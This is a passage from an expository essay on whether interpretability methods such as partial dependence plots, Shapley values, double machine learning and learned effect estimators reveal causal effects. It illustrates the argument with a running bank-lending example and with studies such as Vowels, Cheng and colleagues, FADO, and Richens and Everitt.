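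Zhao and Hastie apply both plots to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In the raw data, houses farther from the main centres of employment cost more. The individual curves slope the other way, which suggests that people will pay more to live near these centres if crime, schools and the other variables in the data are the same. Prices hardly change with air pollution until it reaches a high level, and then they drop. Whether pollution causes the drop depends on whether the other inputs block every back-door path, and Zhao and Hastie acknowledge that they are relying on their own judgement about the causal structure. They recommend using the plots to suggest hypotheses for more careful studies.

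Someone who has a causal graph of the inputs can also let the other inputs respond when one input changes. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) calls the result a total dependence plot. For income, its slope is 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 1, which matches the true effect on repayment. For savings, the slope is still 2, because the plot describes the model's output, which does respond to savings.

### Associations with error bars

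In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) propose the more modest goal of using a model to learn about the distribution of the data. In a traditional scientific model, each part represents something, as the masses do in Newton's equations. The weights of a neural network usually don't, and a single unit in an image network may respond to cats' heads, cars and bees. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat the whole network as an estimate of how the outcome varies with the inputs.

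Their example is a researcher who wants to know how language skills are related to maths skills among Portuguese pupils. A straight line fitted to the pupils' grades rises by 0.77 points in maths for each point in Portuguese, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses everything in the dataset predicts maths grades better, with a mean squared error of 8.9 compared with 16.0 for the line, but none of its parameters measures this relationship. The researcher can instead use a *conditional* partial dependence plot, which averages the network's predictions only over pupils who have a given grade in Portuguese. Like the slope of the line, this plot is an estimate, so its uncertainty should be reported.

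For the bank, the conditional plot has a slope of 1 for income and 3.5 for savings. The savings slope is 0.6 × 2.5 + 2 = 3.5 because borrowers with 1 more in savings earn 2.5 more on average.

| Slope | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.6 | 2 |
| Total dependence | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional partial dependence | 1 | 3.5 |
| Effect of an intervention on repayment | 1 | 0 |

The conditional slopes correctly describe how average repayment differs between borrowers. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that such results reveal only associations unless we make further assumptions, and they disagree with Watson, who treats the results as information about causes. The savings figure supports Freiesleben and colleagues. With enough records, the bank could make the confidence interval around 3.5 arbitrarily narrow without learning what a gift would do.

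### Overlooking a real cause

A researcher might hope that a model's explanation will at least pick out the variables worth studying. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, tested this on 10,000 simulated cases with eight inputs and known causes. One input, X, affects the outcome Y through another input, D:

D = −2X + noise

Y = 2K − D + noise.

Raising X by 1 lowers D by 2, which raises Y by 2. The correlation between X and Y is 0.92. Another input, H, is an effect of Y, so changing H does not change Y.

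A linear regression on all eight inputs gave X a coefficient of about zero. The Shapley values of a neural network ranked K, D and H highest. For a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, both Shapley values and a standard importance measure singled out H and gave the other inputs little weight. Once Vowels removed H and D, X became important in the regression and the neural network, but choosing which variables to remove required knowing the causal graph. The random forest's rankings remained hard to predict.

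The models correctly ranked X as unimportant for predicting Y, because learning X doesn't improve the prediction once we know D. Similarly, if smoking causes cancer only through tar, a model that has measurements of tar may give smoking no weight. A reader who used that model's ranking to choose ways to prevent cancer would wrongly rule out the most useful one, which is not smoking.

In a second simulation, where the inputs were independent and had equal effects, every method ranked them equally. The problem therefore comes from the causal relations among the inputs. Vowels recommends examining each input's association with the outcome separately, or using methods that search for the causal graph. Separate associations would raise X's ranking here, but they would rank H at least as highly.

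### Models built to find causes

Buijsman thinks machine learning can produce scientific explanations when people design it for causal inference. If a model helps us find what an outcome depends on and how strongly, we have what Woodward's definition requires. This involves finding a causal graph and then estimating the strength of its arrows.

Some methods, such as the PC algorithm, find the graph with independence tests. Sen and colleagues run these tests with a classifier. They create artificial data in which two variables are independent given a third, mix these with real data and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it can't, the real variables are probably also independent given the third. Other methods look for the graph that fits the data best. These always return a complete graph, but it may be wrong. Over 100 runs of one such method, by Kalainathan and colleagues, the graph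 contained one true arrow 54 times, the reverse of that arrow 35 times and one particular false arrow 95 times.

Buijsman recommends estimating the strength of an arrow with *double machine learning*, which Chernozhukov and colleagues developed. Suppose we want to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome, and some measured variables affect both.

1. Train a model to predict the treatment from those variables, and record its errors.
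2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same variables, and record its errors.
3. On data not used for training, fit a line that predicts the outcome errors from the treatment errors. Its slope is the estimated effect.

If the bank tries this for savings, with income as the measured variable, the best prediction of savings is 0.2I + 2, which leaves an error of C − 2. The best prediction of repayment is I + 4, which leaves an error of 2(C − 2). The method gives a slope of 2, the same wrong answer as before, because it removes the influence of income but not of caution. Suppose instead that the bank had measured caution and some borrowers had received random gifts. The errors in predicting savings would come from the gifts, there would be no errors in predicting repayment, and the slope would correctly be 0.

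Buijsman also says that ordinary predictive models can't estimate effects correctly, because they ignore how other variables influence the treatment. That is too strong, since an ordinary model gives the right answer for the barometer when the pressure is among its inputs. Double machine learning helps mainly because flexible models distort individual effects when data are limited, but it needs the same causal assumptions as a partial dependence plot.

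Buijsman's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care. Buijsman calls the extra care a confounder, which is a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. But the care was a result of the asthma, so under that policy asthma patients may really have been less likely to die. Using the model to decide who can do without intensive care is dangerous because that decision changes the care patients receive, and the model has no input for care.

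The method has worked better for oil spills. To study how chemical dispersants affect the breakdown of oil, Cao and colleagues drew a causal graph, deciding which way its arrows pointed, and used double machine learning to estimate the arrows' strengths. They found that dispersants increase the number and productivity of the cells that degrade oil. Dispersants slowed the breakdown in water with little salt and sped it up in saltier water. If the graph is right, we can use these results to predict what would happen if someone added dispersant to a particular stretch of water.

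For ordinary predictive models, Buijsman suggests using the methods for studying a network's internal states to extract a small set of equations, and treating those equations as a candidate explanation. Equations extracted from the pneumonia model would still imply that asthma protects patients, so researchers would have to test such candidates with experiments.

### What a model's response implies

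Suppose that changing one input while holding the others fixed changes a model's predictions on average. Cheng and colleagues prove that this happens if and only if the input is a direct cause of the outcome, under these assumptions:

- The data contain exactly the statistical dependencies that the causal graph implies.
- The model captures the probabilities in the data exactly.
- None of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.
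- There are no unmeasured variables.

Users don't need to know how the inputs affect each other. For example, biologists know that gene activity leads to protein production, even when they don't know which genes regulate which.

Unmeasured causes weaken the result because the model may then respond to a *proxy*, a measured effect of an unmeasured cause. The bank's model, for example, responds to savings because savings reflect caution. Cheng and colleagues count a proxy as a suitable substitute for the cause. This makes sense for an expert judging whether a model relies on something relevant, but not for someone who wants to know whether giving people money would help.

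A model can even respond to an input that is neither a cause nor a proxy. Suppose the bank also records lottery winnings, W, which go straight into savings, so that S = 0.2I + C + W. Caution is now S − 0.2I − W, and the fitted model becomes

f = 0.6I + 2S − 2W.

Each unit entered as winnings lowers the prediction by 2, although winning the lottery has no effect on repayment. Cheng and colleagues propose checking whether such an input is associated with the outcome. Winnings are not associated with it, so the check excludes them, but it wouldn't exclude savings. Some other false causes can pass the check, though Cheng and colleagues report that these were rare in their experiments on partly simulated data.

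### Learning to predict effects

In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) estimate the effects of interventions without a predictive model of the outcome. They generate artificial datasets from random causal models, for which they can calculate the effect of every intervention, and train a neural network to estimate these effects from the datasets. For each input in a new table of data, the network estimates how much the outcome would change on average, in standard deviations of the outcome, if someone moved that input from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

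Users don't have to supply a graph, but the choice of artificial datasets still builds causal assumptions into the method. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the best possible network of this kind averages the effects over all the causal models that could have produced the table, weighting each model by how probable the training process makes it. In the earlier example, two worlds give the bank identical records, but savings have no effect in one and each extra unit improves repayment by 2 in the other. If both worlds were equally common in training, the network's best answer would correspond to an effect of 1 per unit, which is wrong in both.

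On new artificial datasets with linear equations and non-normal noise, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. The correlation was 0.79 with normally distributed noise, which makes the direction of causation harder to detect, and 0.83 with hidden common causes. These results are good, but the test data came from the same families of causal models as the training data.

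A test on real data went worse. In a marketing experiment, randomly chosen customers received an e-mail about men's merchandise, others received nothing, and the experimenters recorded who visited the website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that couldn't affect the outcome, because it was the outcome plus noise. Their network should have estimated an effect near zero for this column and matched the experiment's result for the e-mail. It did neither, estimating 1.03 for the column and −0.01 for the e-mail (interval −0.06 to 0.09). The researchers attribute the error on the e-mail to the network's tendency to underestimate the size of effects.

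They also ran the network on 124 randomized trials, where its estimates correlated at 0.85 with the trials' results. A method designed to estimate the effect of one chosen treatment reached 0.96. But randomization ensures that the treatment's association with the outcome reflects its effect, so a method that only reported associations should also do well on this test.

When the network's estimates are less accurate, they vary more between random resamples of the data, so users get some warning of errors. But resampling can't help the bank distinguish its two worlds, because every resample fits both.

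### Does good prediction require causal knowledge?

A sufficiently capable learner may have to discover causes even if no one designs it to. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a theorem of this kind about an agent that makes decisions while someone intervenes on its environment and tells it what has changed. If the agent's decisions stay close to optimal under a wide enough range of interventions, we can work out from them an approximate causal model of the variables that matter to its goal. The model becomes more accurate as the decisions get closer to optimal, and it is exact when they are optimal.

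The lending example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a lender wants to approve exactly the applicants whose repayment score will be at least 47, and employers start paying money into people's savings. Our applicant's score is 44. In the world where savings have no effect on the score, a good lender refuses the applicant however large the payment is, but in the world where each unit of savings adds 2 points, it approves the applicant once the payment reaches 1.5. We can therefore vary the payment, find where the decision changes, and divide the 3 points the applicant needed by that payment to get the effect of savings, 3/1.5 = 2.

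The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an agent. The bank's model fails as soon as employers pay into savings, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition, and more training on the same kind of records wouldn't help. The theorem also doesn't specify how the causal knowledge is stored, so researchers who look inside the agent may not find a separate part for each variable. The theorem applies to decisions that don't change the other variables relevant to the agent's goal. In 2025, Richens and other colleagues proved a related result, that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals requiring many steps must have learned a model that predicts the results of its actions.

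Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested what a network learns from prediction alone. After their network had learned to predict planetary orbits in simulated solar systems, they trained it further to output the force on a planet. The forces it output did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the best-fitting formula varied between groups of solar systems. Posner and colleagues call this the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation.

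One can predict orbits without knowing about forces. A planet's past positions determine its ellipse, and continuing the ellipse gives its future positions, as Kepler could do before Newton. But if an intervention suddenly doubled the sun's mass, a planet on a circular orbit would swing in to a third of its former distance. A network that continued the old circle would get this wrong, and training on undisturbed orbits would not correct the error. PkANN's training data, by contrast, covered universes with different parameters, so the network had to learn what difference the parameters make.

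Other scientific models give mixed evidence. Buijsman cites a climate model that violates the conservation of energy, especially outside the range of its training data. The networks trained on gene activity also support the sceptics. Posner and colleagues conclude that we can't extract explanatory structure from a trained network that never learned it. They propose building models from reusable mechanisms, each with some variables and a function that describes how those variables change, but so far this is a design for future research.

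The features in protein models that match known binding sites are more encouraging, since the networks were trained without binding-site labels. But researchers could recognize these features only because biologists had already discovered the binding sites. If a feature matched nothing known, a laboratory would have to alter the protein to find out whether the feature had any biological meaning.
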